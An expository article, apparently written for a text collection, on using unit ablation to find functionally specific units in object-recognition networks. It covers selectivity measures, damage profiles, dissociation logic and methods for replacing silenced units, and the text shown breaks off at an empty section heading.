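# Using ablation to find functionally specific units in object-recognition networks

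## Background: units, categories and the reason for removing parts

Ablation is a method for finding out what each part of a trained neural network contributes to its performance. A researcher silences one part, runs the network on the same images as before, and counts its errors. In object-recognition networks, the parts are usually single units. The interesting result is a selective loss, where removing a unit makes the network fail on bicycles, for example, but leaves its performance on dogs unchanged.

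Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" to mean an experiment in which engineers leave a component out of a design and train the network again from the start. In unit ablation, researchers remove units after training and do not retrain the network, so its new errors show what the trained network depended on.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. An image-recognition network turns those numbers into a label through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of earlier ones. Most of the networks in ablation studies are convolutional, which means that their layers consist largely of filters: small blocks of weights that slide across the grid. At every position the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias.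 A rectifier (ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit") then replaces any negative result with zero and lets positive results through. For filter *u* at position *p* the output is

a_u(p) = max(0, b_u + Σ_i w_{u,i} · x_i(p))

where the x_i(p) are the numbers under the filter at that position, the w_{u,i} are its weights and b_u is its bias.

Sliding one filter over the whole image produces a map, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the image matches the pattern in the filter's weights and low or zero values elsewhere. A layer has many channels, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input. VGG-16, the network that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 channels. Three fully connected layers follow, in which neurons have no spatial position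 and each takes every value from the previous layer as input.

A "unit" is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) instead counts each position in a channel separately, which is how it arrives at 500,000 neurons for the network now known as AlexNet. AlexNet has far fewer units when counted by channel. The channel is the natural choice for ablation because the same weights apply at every position, so silencing the whole channel removes its response to a pattern wherever the pattern appears in the picture.

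Units in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes edge and curve detectors in early layers and detectors for floppy ears or wheels in later ones. The weights often show how a later unit combines the outputs of earlier ones. For example, one car detector in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, responds when earlier units detect windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

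The last layer has one unit for each label the network can give, and the output of that unit is the class score. A function called softmax converts the scores s_k into positive numbers that sum to one, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), so raising one class's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Silencing a unit in an earlier layer raises some scores and lowers others, but the network's answer for an image changes only if a different class then has the highest score. Ablation can therefore improve accuracy on some classes while reducing it on others.

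### Training and scoring

The weights start at random values. The network labels a batch of training photographs, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the training images, the network labels most of them correctly. No step assigns a unit to a category, so any specialisation among the units is a by-product of training, and researchers have to look for it.

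Most training uses one of two collections of photographs, ImageNet or Places. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of ImageNet with 1,000 object classes and one correct label per image. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) presents the Places collection, which is labelled by scene instead of object. Its standard benchmark has about 1.8 million training images in 365 classes, such as bedroom or ski resort. The choice of collection affects what an ablation can reveal. For example, a wheel is part of the labelled object in an ImageNet photograph of a bicycle, but it is one of several objects in a Places photograph of a garage.

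A network can memorise its training images, so its accuracy should be measured on held-out images, which were not used in training. For ImageNet, Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing with the labels withheld. Ablation studies mostly use the validation images, of which there are 50 per class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring, so an answer can still count as correct when the network ranks an unlabelled object in the photograph above the labelled one. Top-1 accuracy is more sensitive to ablation, because an image whose correct class drops from first place to third becomes an error under top-1 but not under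 top-5.

Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide large effects on a few of them. If silencing one unit made a network fail on every image in five ImageNet classes and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point. Testing whether a unit matters for some categories and not others therefore requires scoring each category separately.

### Responding to wheels and mattering for wheeled things

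Researchers usually find out what a channel responds to by sorting a large set of photographs by how strongly each one excites it and looking at the top of the list. For a channel in a late layer, the top photographs might all show wheels, such as those of carts, bicycles and lorries. Which categories should the network recognize less accurately if someone removes that channel?

The images that activate a channel most strongly may not show which categories the network will recognize less well without it. Removing a channel that responds to wheels could reasonably be expected to harm recognition of bicycles, tractors and carts, but not spaniels. However, later layers may give the channel's output very little weight and rely on frames and handlebars to identify bicycles. Other channels may also respond to wheels and compensate for the loss. Bau and colleagues found that more than one unit in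 VGG-16 matched several visual concepts, including "airplane" and "head". The channel may also respond to something absent from the images that activate it most strongly. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and an observer who had seen only the cars would not predict any harm to cats. Weights can also be negative. If a wheel counts as evidence against "dogsled", removing the wheel channel could cause the network to classify some horse carts as dogsleds, and might even slightly improve its recognition of real dogsleds.

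Even a complete record of what excites the channel is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because it covers only the path from the image to the unit. Answering the question about categories requires testing the path from the unit to the class scores by intervening on the channel. Researchers fix its output so that it no longer depends on the image, leave everything else alone, and compare accuracy before and after.

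In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a wheel-selective unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. As expected, the three classes that lost the most accuracy were ones in which wheels are an important part of the object, and accuracy over all 1,000 classes hardly changed. Bau and colleagues asked a similar question about units that respond to trees in a network trained only on scene labels: whether the response is a spurious correlation or the units have a causal role in distinguishing scenes.

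The range of possible effects of removing a unit is easiest to see in a very small network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2019) trained one to read handwritten digits. They then silenced the 20 units in its first hidden layer (a layer between the input and the class scores) one at a time. The intact network correctly identified 94.6 per cent of the test digits.

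- Without unit 19, overall accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points, and the digit 1 bore far more of the damage than any other.
- Without unit 12, it fell by 44.5 points. The digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points, 6 and 8 lost around 30, and the rest lost less than 10.
- Without unit 6, it fell by only 1.4 points.
- Without unit 3, it fell by 25.4 points, yet accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7.

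Unit 19 is the sort of unit that a search for specialisation should turn up. Unit 12 matters a great deal more to the network, but it serves several digits at once. (Large networks have more to spare, and in them a single unit seldom moves the overall figure this far.)

*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, a review of brain-lesion research, explains that if damage to structure X impairs process Y, then damage to X is sufficient to impair Y but may not be necessary. Similarly, if removing the wheel channel impairs the network's recognition of bicycles, then that recognition depended on the channel, but it may also have depended on many others.

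### A method from neurology

The reasoning behind ablation is older than neural networks. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient, nicknamed Tan, who could say only that one syllable but still understood speech, and who had damage in the left frontal lobe. From this and later cases Broca argued for a speech centre in that part of the brain, as *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* recounts. He was not the first to connect language with a particular place in the brain, and his evidence was disputed. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, Pierre Marie objected early in the twentieth century that the damage to Tan's left hemisphere was extensive and the examination of the patient inadequate. Despite such objections, the same form of inference remained in use. When a patient loses one ability but keeps others,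 the site of the damage becomes a candidate for a specialised region.

Face recognition is the standard case. Prosopagnosia is the loss of the ability to recognise people by their faces. Josephs and Josephs (2024), in *Prosopagnosia*, date the first case report to 1867 and the name to 1947. *Persistent task-specific impairment of holistic face processing in acquired prosopagnosia* (Leong, Hussain Ismail and Estudillo, 2025) describes a recent patient, DS, who had trouble with faces after a stroke. DS scored 32 on a test of memory for faces, where people of similar background averaged 62.8. On a parallel test with cars, DS scored 49 against an average of 53.4, well within the normal spread. The car test is informative because a low score on faces alone could come from poor eyesight or poor memory. Few patients show such a clear difference, and Albonico and Barton (2019), in *Progress in perceptual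 research*, still treat whether the deficit is specific to faces as an open issue.

Neurologists cannot choose where brain damage occurs. *Structure–function relationships across scales* points out that a lesion may span several functional regions, and that often no one tested the patient beforehand. A researcher working on a network can choose exactly which unit to silence, measure the network's accuracy on every category beforehand, and restore the unit before silencing the next. Few experiments on brains allow close to this much control.

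### Who uses it, and for what

Interpretability researchers want to explain how a particular network arrives at its answers. Much of their work consists of describing units ("wheel detector", "curve detector"), and a description based only on a unit's responses is easy to get wrong. Olah and colleagues argue for studying networks empirically, as biologists study organisms, and for making falsifiable claims about them. On their view, someone who understands a group of connected units should be able to predict what will change after an edit to the weights. Ablation is the simplest such edit. Engineers who prune networks also remove units, but they want a smaller, faster network that is just as accurate, so they look for units whose removal has little effect. Researchers searching for specialised units look instead for those whose removal impairs a particular function.

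Neuroscientists use ablation to study a different problem, which is how much neurons with clear preferences matter. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain that neuroscience long concentrated on these neurons, partly because of the limits of recording technology, and that neurons with ambiguous preferences have since been found to carry much of the information relevant to a task. Silencing the clearly tuned neurons one by one would show how much they matter, but this is technically very difficult in a living brain, whereas it is routine in an artificial network. Some researchers use artificial networks to test the logic of lesion studies, as in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. Others treat them as models of vision, encouraged by the finding that activity in later stages of the primate visual system corresponds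 best to activity in later layers of a network.

If the wheel channel of an AlexNet proves necessary for recognising tractors, an interpretability researcher has learned something about the system under study, but a neuroscientist has learned only about a model and needs a further argument to draw a conclusion about the brain. Barrett and colleagues are cautious about drawing such conclusions because artificial networks do not communicate in spikes, their usual learning procedure is not biologically plausible, and it remains an open question whether they represent images as brains do.

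## Deciding what would count as a functionally specific unit

In an AlexNet trained on Places, Zhou and colleagues found a channel in the fifth convolutional layer that responds most strongly to beds. It is natural to call it a bed unit, but someone who does so could be making any of four claims:

- The unit responds more strongly to beds than to other things.
- This trained network needs the unit to recognise places with beds in them.
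- The unit is sufficient for the network to recognise those places.
- No network could recognise those places without a unit of this kind.

Recordings of the unit's output can show that it responds most strongly to beds, but only silencing it can show that the network depends on it. People often conflate these two claims. When Zhou and colleagues silenced the unit, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, while accuracy over all 365 classes went from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent. Dependence is a matter of degree here, since the fall on youth hostels was a net loss of 46 of that class's 200 validation images, and the network still recognised others without the unit.

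To test sufficiency, the researcher instead keeps the unit, silences the rest of its layer and checks whether the network still recognises bedrooms. With only one of 256 channels active, it almost certainly would not, so in practice the test applies to groups of units. A unit can also meet one criterion without meeting the other. Suppose two channels carry the same bed signal and the network can manage with either. Each is sufficient to supply the signal but neither is necessary, so silencing them one at a time does not reveal their role. If instead the network recognises a bedroom only when a bed channel and a window channel are both active, each channel is necessary but not sufficient. Some researchers train a new classifier on the output of the chosen units alone. If it succeeds, those units contain enough information for the task, but the original network may not use that information.

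Ablating units in a trained network cannot establish the claim about all networks. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) explains that the rest of the network adapted to the unit's presence during training. To find out whether a network could work without such a unit, researchers have to train a network that never has one.

In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) took a VGG-16 that could recognise both faces and objects and identified the 20 per cent of filters in its last convolutional layer whose loss most impaired face recognition. Silencing them cut face accuracy from 92.54 to 30.45 per cent. They then trained the network further with those filters permanently silenced, and face accuracy recovered fully. The original network therefore needed those filters, but the same architecture could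 learn to recognise faces without them. Miao and Dobs did not identify the units that took over, so the retrained network may have developed new face filters elsewhere. Whether a network could recognise faces with no specialised filters remains open.

### The class selectivity index

The first of the four claims needs a measure of response selectivity. A common one is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. For each image, average the channel's output over all positions. Then average over the images of each class, which gives one mean per class. Call the highest of these μmax and the mean over all the other classes μ−max. The index is

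selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max)

Outputs after a rectifier are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average output for every class, to 1, for a unit active on one class only. A unit that responds twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest scores 1/3. (A dead unit, with no output for any image, would give 0/0. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the score 0.)

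Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low on the class selectivity index. Suppose a network has ten classes and a unit's mean outputs for them are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9. The highest mean is 1.9 and the others average 1.4, so the index is 0.5/3.3, or about 0.15. Yet the unit's output helps to show where an image's class falls in the list, and later layers could use it for all ten classes. Mutual information does reflect this, because it measures how much a unit's output reduces uncertainty about the class. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's outputs, class selectivity went down and mutual information went up.

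High scores can mislead as well. In a network with 1,000 classes, a wheel unit that responds equally to 20 of them and not at all to the rest scores 0.96, almost the same as a unit that responds to only one class. The index also compares averages, so a few strong responses can give a high score to a unit that is usually silent. For example, a unit might output 10 for one in ten images of tractors and one in a hundred images of anything else, and zero for all other images. Its means would be 1.0 and 0.1, and its index 0.82. It would miss 90 per cent of tractors, and if every class had the same number of images, about 99 per cent of the images that activated it would show something else.

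Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that this problem is common in practice. They recorded AlexNet units' responses to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection, such as informedness, which is the share of preferred-class images that put the unit's output above a threshold, plus the share of all other images that leave it below, minus 1. The imaginary tractor unit scores 0.10 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.09. They conclude that these networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. This conclusion is about how units respond, and a network can still need a unit that is a poor detector.

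Because the index is differentiable, Leavitt and Morcos could add it to the quantity that training minimises, to penalise selective responses directly. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small collection of photographs, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, making selectivity 20 times lower reduced accuracy by only about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity even slightly reduced accuracy.

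Leavitt and Morcos's experiment is good evidence that networks can classify images well without learning strongly class-selective units. They also tested whether the penalty on selectivity had only moved it from single units into weighted combinations of them. Selectivity had mostly fallen in the combinations too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the amount they could recover hardly changed. The experiment leaves open whether silencing a unit in a low-selectivity network would harm a few classes or all of them.

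### The damage profile

Causal specificity is about where the damage falls. If A(c) is the intact network's accuracy on class c and A_u(c) is its accuracy with unit u silenced, the class accuracy drop is

d_u(c) = A(c) − A_u(c)

The damage profile is the list of these drops for every class. When every class has the same number of test images, the profile's average equals the drop in overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues summarise the profile by its maximum. For the bed unit, the maximum is 23 points and the average is 0.2. The minimum is often slightly negative because accuracy improves for some classes.

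A high maximum shows that the unit matters to at least one class, but not that the damage is confined to that class. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 20 points on hot springs and has no effect on other classes has the same maximum as one whose removal lowers accuracy by 20 points on every class. A study should therefore also report the average drop and the number of classes whose drop exceeds a stated threshold. The threshold should not be too small, because with 50 images per class, one changed answer shifts a class's accuracy by two points.

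### The task segregation index

Some studies compare two tasks instead of hundreds of classes. For a network trained on faces and objects, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, introduced an index of how far the two tasks depend on different filters. Each ablation has a target task, the one the silenced filters supposedly serve. If D_target and D_other are the proportional drops in performance on the two tasks, the score for that ablation is

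S = (D_target − D_other) / (D_target + D_other)

The task segregation index is the average of S over the two ablations, one for each task. The formula has the same form as the class selectivity index, so a score of 1/3 again means that the ablation damaged the target task twice as much as the other task. A score of 0 means equal damage, and a negative score means that the ablation damaged the other task more.

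The drops are measured as a proportion of intact accuracy because the two tasks may start from different levels. In Miao and Dobs's network, intact accuracy was 92.54 per cent on faces and 52.34 per cent on objects. A drop of 20 percentage points would therefore be a 22 per cent loss on faces but a 38 per cent loss on objects.

The first two rows of the table give an invented case. The third is a different ablation, of filters that the network hardly uses.

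| Filters silenced | Drop on target task | Drop on other task | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face filters | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Object filters | 60% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Barely used filters | 2% | 0.2% | 0.82 |

The combined index for the face and object filters is the average of 0.60 and 0.33, or 0.47. The barely used filters score far higher, although silencing them has almost no effect. Dividing by the sum removes all information about the size of the damage, so a segregation index means little unless the drops are reported with it.

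The formula has two other weaknesses. First, S stays within its usual range of −1 to 1 only when neither task improves. If silencing a set of filters lowers performance on the target task by 10 per cent and raises it on the other by 2 per cent, S is 12/8, or 1.5. Second, proportional drops are not corrected for guessing. Chance on a ten-way task is 10 per cent, so a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 10 per cent is a complete loss, but it counts as a drop of only 89 per cent. This error is negligible when there are hundreds of possible answers.

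### Single and double dissociation

Neurologists use the term single dissociation when damage impairs one ability much more than another. In a network, it means that silencing a set of units harms one task much more than another. The set may serve the more impaired task, but that task may also just be easier to disrupt. For example, almost any damage might leave a network unable to tell dog breeds apart but still able to tell dogs from cars.

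In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, Tamura (2024) trained networks with parallel streams of convolutional layers, and in most of the networks colour information separated from shape information. Deleting the colour stream reduced accuracy on animate images, while deleting the shape stream reduced accuracy on both animate and inanimate images. The colour result is a single dissociation. Because neither deletion reduced accuracy on inanimate images while sparing animate ones, recognition of animate images may just be easier to disrupt.

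A double dissociation requires a second ablation with the opposite result, in which silencing set B harms task 2 much more than task 1. If task 1 were simply more fragile, silencing B should also have harmed it more. The invented face and object filters meet this standard, with damage ratios of four to one and two to one in opposite directions. Even a double dissociation does not prove that the network contains two separate modules, and critics of lesion research have long disputed that inference.

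The averaged segregation index can hide the difference between a single and a double dissociation. Suppose silencing set A reduces performance by 95 per cent on task 1 and only 5 per cent on task 2, while silencing set B reduces it by 45 per cent on task 2 and 55 per cent on task 1. The scores are 0.9 and −0.1, so the average is a fairly high 0.4, even though performance fell more on task 1 in both ablations. To claim a double dissociation, researchers should require each score to reach a minimum (1/3, say) that they set before silencing anything.

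### Specific for what?

Ablating the wheel unit from the previous section harms recognition of several classes of wheeled things, so the unit does not fit a definition of specificity based on single classes. It may be specific for a domain, if the domain is wheeled vehicles. But the researcher has to choose the domain beforehand, because every unit would be specific for something if the 20 classes that its loss damages most could be called a domain.

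Some units do not fit any ordinary domain. Zhou and colleagues silenced a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background, and the most damaged classes included ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle. The damage is narrow and easy to understand, but it follows a visual feature shared by several categories. The unit could fairly be called specific for a feature, and testing that description would require new images of ambulances with and without lettering.

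Specificity for a task is also different because a task depends on what the network must do with the images as well as on what they show. Miao and Dobs's network had to tell 1,714 people apart by their faces and sort other photographs into 423 object categories, so the two tasks differed in both the kind of image and the kind of judgement. If silencing a filter impairs only the face task, the filter may be specific to faces or to fine distinctions between similar things. Telling car models apart would be a useful third task because it requires fine distinctions without faces, as the car test did with the patient DS.

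Ablating an early channel that detects vertical edges might reduce accuracy on every category by 30 per cent. Its maximum class accuracy drop would be large, but its segregation score would be 0, so by the definition of causal specificity the channel would be important but not specific. Such units are probably common in early layers. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, ablations did more harm in early layers than in later ones. A search that ranks units from all layers by total damage is therefore likely to find general-purpose units first. Intermediate cases are harder to classify. If ablating a unit reduces accuracy by 60 per cent on faces and 30 per cent on everything else, its segregation score is 1/3. Whether to call it a face unit is partly a matter of taste, so it is better to report that faces depend on it twice as much as other categories do.

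A unit is most awkward to classify when removing it lowers accuracy on a class it barely responds to. Suppose a channel responds strongly to ambulances and weakly to bicycles. Several other channels also help the network recognise ambulances, but none can replace this channel's weak signal for bicycles. Silencing the channel then lowers accuracy only on bicycles, so the causal definition makes it specific for bicycles even though it responds more strongly to ambulances. A unit must still respond to at least some images of a class to be specific for it, because setting its output to zero cannot change the result for an image on which the output was already zero.

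To measure how often this kind of mismatch might matter, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy without a given unit, based on the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 Places classes. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38 per cent of units. Random guessing would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time, so a unit's responses are clearly informative, but the classifier still predicted the wrong class for most units.

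### Whether the measures agree

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, compared measures of specialisation in a network small enough to control completely. They silenced one of its two 25-neuron modules at a time. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). A module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit, "odd" or "even".

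They measured the link between each module and each digit in three ways:

- Probing: they froze the network and trained a new classifier to identify the digit from one module's output.
- Ablation: they trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules, blanked one module and measured the loss on each digit.
- Correlation: they kept one digit the same, varied the other and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

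These roughly measure what information a module contains, what the readout needs from it and what it responds to. Béna and Goodman rescaled each measure M to (M − b)/(1 − b), where b is the value expected with no link, such as chance accuracy. A module's specialisation is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. The network's specialisation is half the absolute difference between the two modules' values, which reaches 1 only if the modules specialise completely in opposite digits. Because they do not divide by a sum, small effects give small scores. For drops of 2 and 0.2 per cent, a plain difference gives 0.018, whereas the segregation formula gives 0.82.

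The three measures showed similar trends, which suggests that they were measuring something real in common. Béna and Goodman then tested whether wiring a network as separate modules makes the modules specialise. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present, and calculated structural modularity as Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the modules are completely separate. Specialisation was weak even at Q above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections were present, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. Structural modularity therefore does not guarantee functional specialisation, even in a task designed to divide neatly in two.

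Specialisation was also stronger when modules had few neurons or few connections between them, and weaker when both modules saw both digits or when the two digits were often the same. It changed over the time steps in which the network processed its input. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. While only one digit was visible, both modules started to specialise in that digit. A specialisation score for a recurrent network like this one should therefore come with the time step at which it was measured.

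The measures may agree largely because the setup is simple. In the main comparison each module received a different image, so its responses and its causal role could hardly point to different digits unless the other module sent it much information. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, made a similar comparison for single channels in a VGG-16 trained on faces and objects. They ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by four measures of face selectivity and by the damage from silencing them. The strongest correlation between a response measure and the damage ranking was −0.29. (Lado and Dobs treat this as agreement, so the minus sign presumably comes from giving the most important channel the lowest rank number.) Yet when they trained classifiers to identify faces from the 96 channels chosen by each response measure, all four sets did about equally well. Many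 channels in that layer evidently contain information about whose face is in the picture, and a ranking by face selectivity is a poor predictor of which ones silencing would do the most damage to the network's performance.

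## Choosing what to silence and what to put in its place

How a researcher silences a channel can affect whether the channel appears necessary for recognising bedrooms. The researcher must choose how much of a layer to hold constant, at what value, and where in the sequence of operations to intervene.

### A position, a channel or a mixture of channels

The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels, each a map of 13 × 13 positions. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, counted every position in every channel as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264. They recorded responses to faces in networks with random weights and found that selectivity differed between positions of the same channel, even though one filter computes them all.

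Researchers usually ablate a whole channel rather than a single position. If they silence a wheel channel at only one position, the network can still detect a wheel slightly further along, so the test shows only whether the network depends on detecting a wheel at that exact place. Silencing several channels together can reveal a function they share, as when two channels carry the same bed signal.

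A researcher can also silence a mixture of channels. At any one position, the layer's output is a list of 256 numbers, or a vector with one axis per channel. Later filters take weighted sums of these numbers, so the network can represent a pattern as a combination of channels as well as in a single one. Morcos and colleagues use the word "direction" for both cases. To silence a direction, the researcher takes a vector v of length 1, removes the part of the activity h that lies along it, and adds a constant amount c in its place:

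h′ = h − (v · h)v + cv

If v lies along one channel's axis, this is ordinary unit ablation. Otherwise it changes several channels at once, sometimes to impossible values. Suppose two channels have outputs of 5 and 10, v is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 0. The activity along v is 11, and setting it to 0 leaves outputs of −1.6 and 1.2, but a channel can't have a negative output after a rectifier.

### What to put in its place

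Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the term "total ablation" for any method whose replacement value contains no information about the image being tested. Four such methods are in use or proposed, and each answers a slightly different question:

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. For a unit with a rectifier, it asks what the network does if it never detects the unit's pattern.
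- Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over many images. It asks what the network loses when the unit stays at its usual level but stops varying.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's output on another image, chosen at random. It asks how much it matters that the unit's output belongs to the image being classified.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises the ablated network's average loss, measured against the intact network's own predictions. It asks how well the network could do with no information from the unit.

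Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information the unit carried. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the image as a different image or as a kind of input absent from its training data. They imagine a classifier that receives only two possible images and tells them apart by a single component. Deleting the component's information should make the classifier assign each label a probability of 0.5. Inserting the component's value from the other image makes it assign the wrong label a probability of 1.

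Optimal ablation never gives a higher average loss than the other three methods. Resampling picks constants at random, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson tested 156 components of GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. So most of the damage measured with the usual methods was spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the percentages may be very different for channels in an image network.

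In a study of categories, the researcher should average a channel's output over images from all the categories. If they replace a bed channel's output with its average over bedroom photographs alone, the network will receive the usual evidence of a bed for every image, and bedroom accuracy may not fall at all. The researcher should also fit the optimal constant on all the categories, using different images from those used for testing. Even then, this constant minimises the average loss over all images, and another might do less damage to a particular class.

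### How zero and the mean can give opposite verdicts

Suppose one image in ten shows a tractor, and a unit outputs 10 on every tractor image and 0 on all others, so its mean output is 1. The network labels an image "tractor" whenever the unit's output plus the evidence from all other units is above zero. That other evidence is −0.5 for tractor images and −0.8 for the others. The totals are therefore 9.5 and −0.8, so the intact network is always right.

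| Replacement value | Accuracy on tractors | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0% | 100% |
| Mean (1) | 100% | 0% |
| Value from a random image | 10% | 90% |
| A well-chosen constant (0.6) | 100% | 100% |

The unit appears necessary only for tractors under zero ablation, but for everything except tractors under mean ablation. Fixing its output at 0.6 shows that the network doesn't need the unit's information at all. The other units already separate the two groups, and zero and mean ablation only put the threshold in the wrong place.

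The mean does so much harm here because the unit never outputs 1 on a real image. Zero is a familiar output, but not in combination with the other units' response to a tractor. Li and Janson point out that almost any intervention creates an unfamiliar combination, since the other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining a given neuron's output. This is a problem only if later layers treat the combination differently from a familiar one, because the drop in accuracy then partly reflects their reaction to a strange input. If two replacement values give different damage profiles, a study should report both.

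Morcos and colleagues compared setting channels to zero with setting them to their mean activation at each position in the map, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they silenced more channels, the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. The mean probably did more damage because many channels are silent over most of a typical image, whereas a channel fixed at its means is slightly active everywhere. When many channels are fixed this way, later layers receive weak evidence for many patterns at once, which no photograph would produce.

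Replacing a unit's output with zero does more damage than replacing it with the mean when the unit is always active. If the output is always between 9 and 11, later layers will have adapted to a contribution of about 10, so setting it to zero removes far more than the information in its small variations. In Li and Janson's GPT-2 experiment, the average damage was 0.0584 with zero and 0.0405 with the mean.

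Training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero, can also make zero a safer replacement value, because later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson note that zero ablation then measures deletion more accurately, but that dropout also encourages the network to spread each function over many units. Ablating a single unit in such a network may therefore do little damage to recognition of any category.

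### Where to make the cut

Zhou and colleagues describe silencing a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, and they used both AlexNet and ResNet18. In AlexNet, the filter's output is then zero, and it stays zero after the rectifier. In ResNet18, batch normalisation comes between the filter and the rectifier. In a trained network it converts a filter output x into

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the filter's mean and standard deviation as estimated during training, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. If a researcher zeroes only the filter's weights and bias, x is 0 and the channel's value is β − γμ/σ.

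Suppose μ is −2, σ and γ are 1, and β is 0.5. The "silenced" channel then has a value of 2.5 at every position in every image, which is two standard deviations above its average, and the rectifier passes it unchanged. If μ were +2 instead, the value would be −1.5 and the rectifier would turn it into the intended zero. The mistake can go unnoticed in some channels and greatly distort the results for others.

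Setting γ to zero leaves β, which is the channel's average before the rectifier, so this is a kind of mean ablation. To make the channel's output zero, the researcher can set both γ and β to zero or multiply the channel by zero after normalisation. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) also places its "gates", multipliers that normally equal 1, after normalisation. The network must also be in evaluation mode, because in training mode later normalisation layers would recalculate μ and σ from the ablated activity and could hide part of the damage.

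Residual networks such as ResNet18 have skip connections, which add the input x of a block of layers to the block's computation F(x), giving ReLU(x + F(x)). If a channel arrives with a value of 7 and the block adds 2, silencing that channel in the block's last convolution changes the result from 9 to 7. This tests only the block's own contribution, because the skip connection still carries what earlier blocks put into the channel. Silencing the channel after the addition removes the full 9, although the next block may add to the channel again. Silencing a channel in the block's first convolution avoids the problem, because its output can reach the rest of the network only through the second convolution.

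Zero is a natural "off" state for a unit with a rectifier, since every negative input produces it and later layers received zeros throughout training. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a set of vectors, usually use a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies the input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Inputs of −1 and −2 give about −0.16 and −0.05, and only an input of exactly 0 gives 0, so a GELU neuron has no single "off" value. Setting one slightly negative neuron to zero makes little difference, because GELU never goes below about −0.17, but the differences can add up over hundreds of neurons. The outputs of attention heads have no rectifier, and zero may be far outside their usual range.

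### The cost of testing every unit

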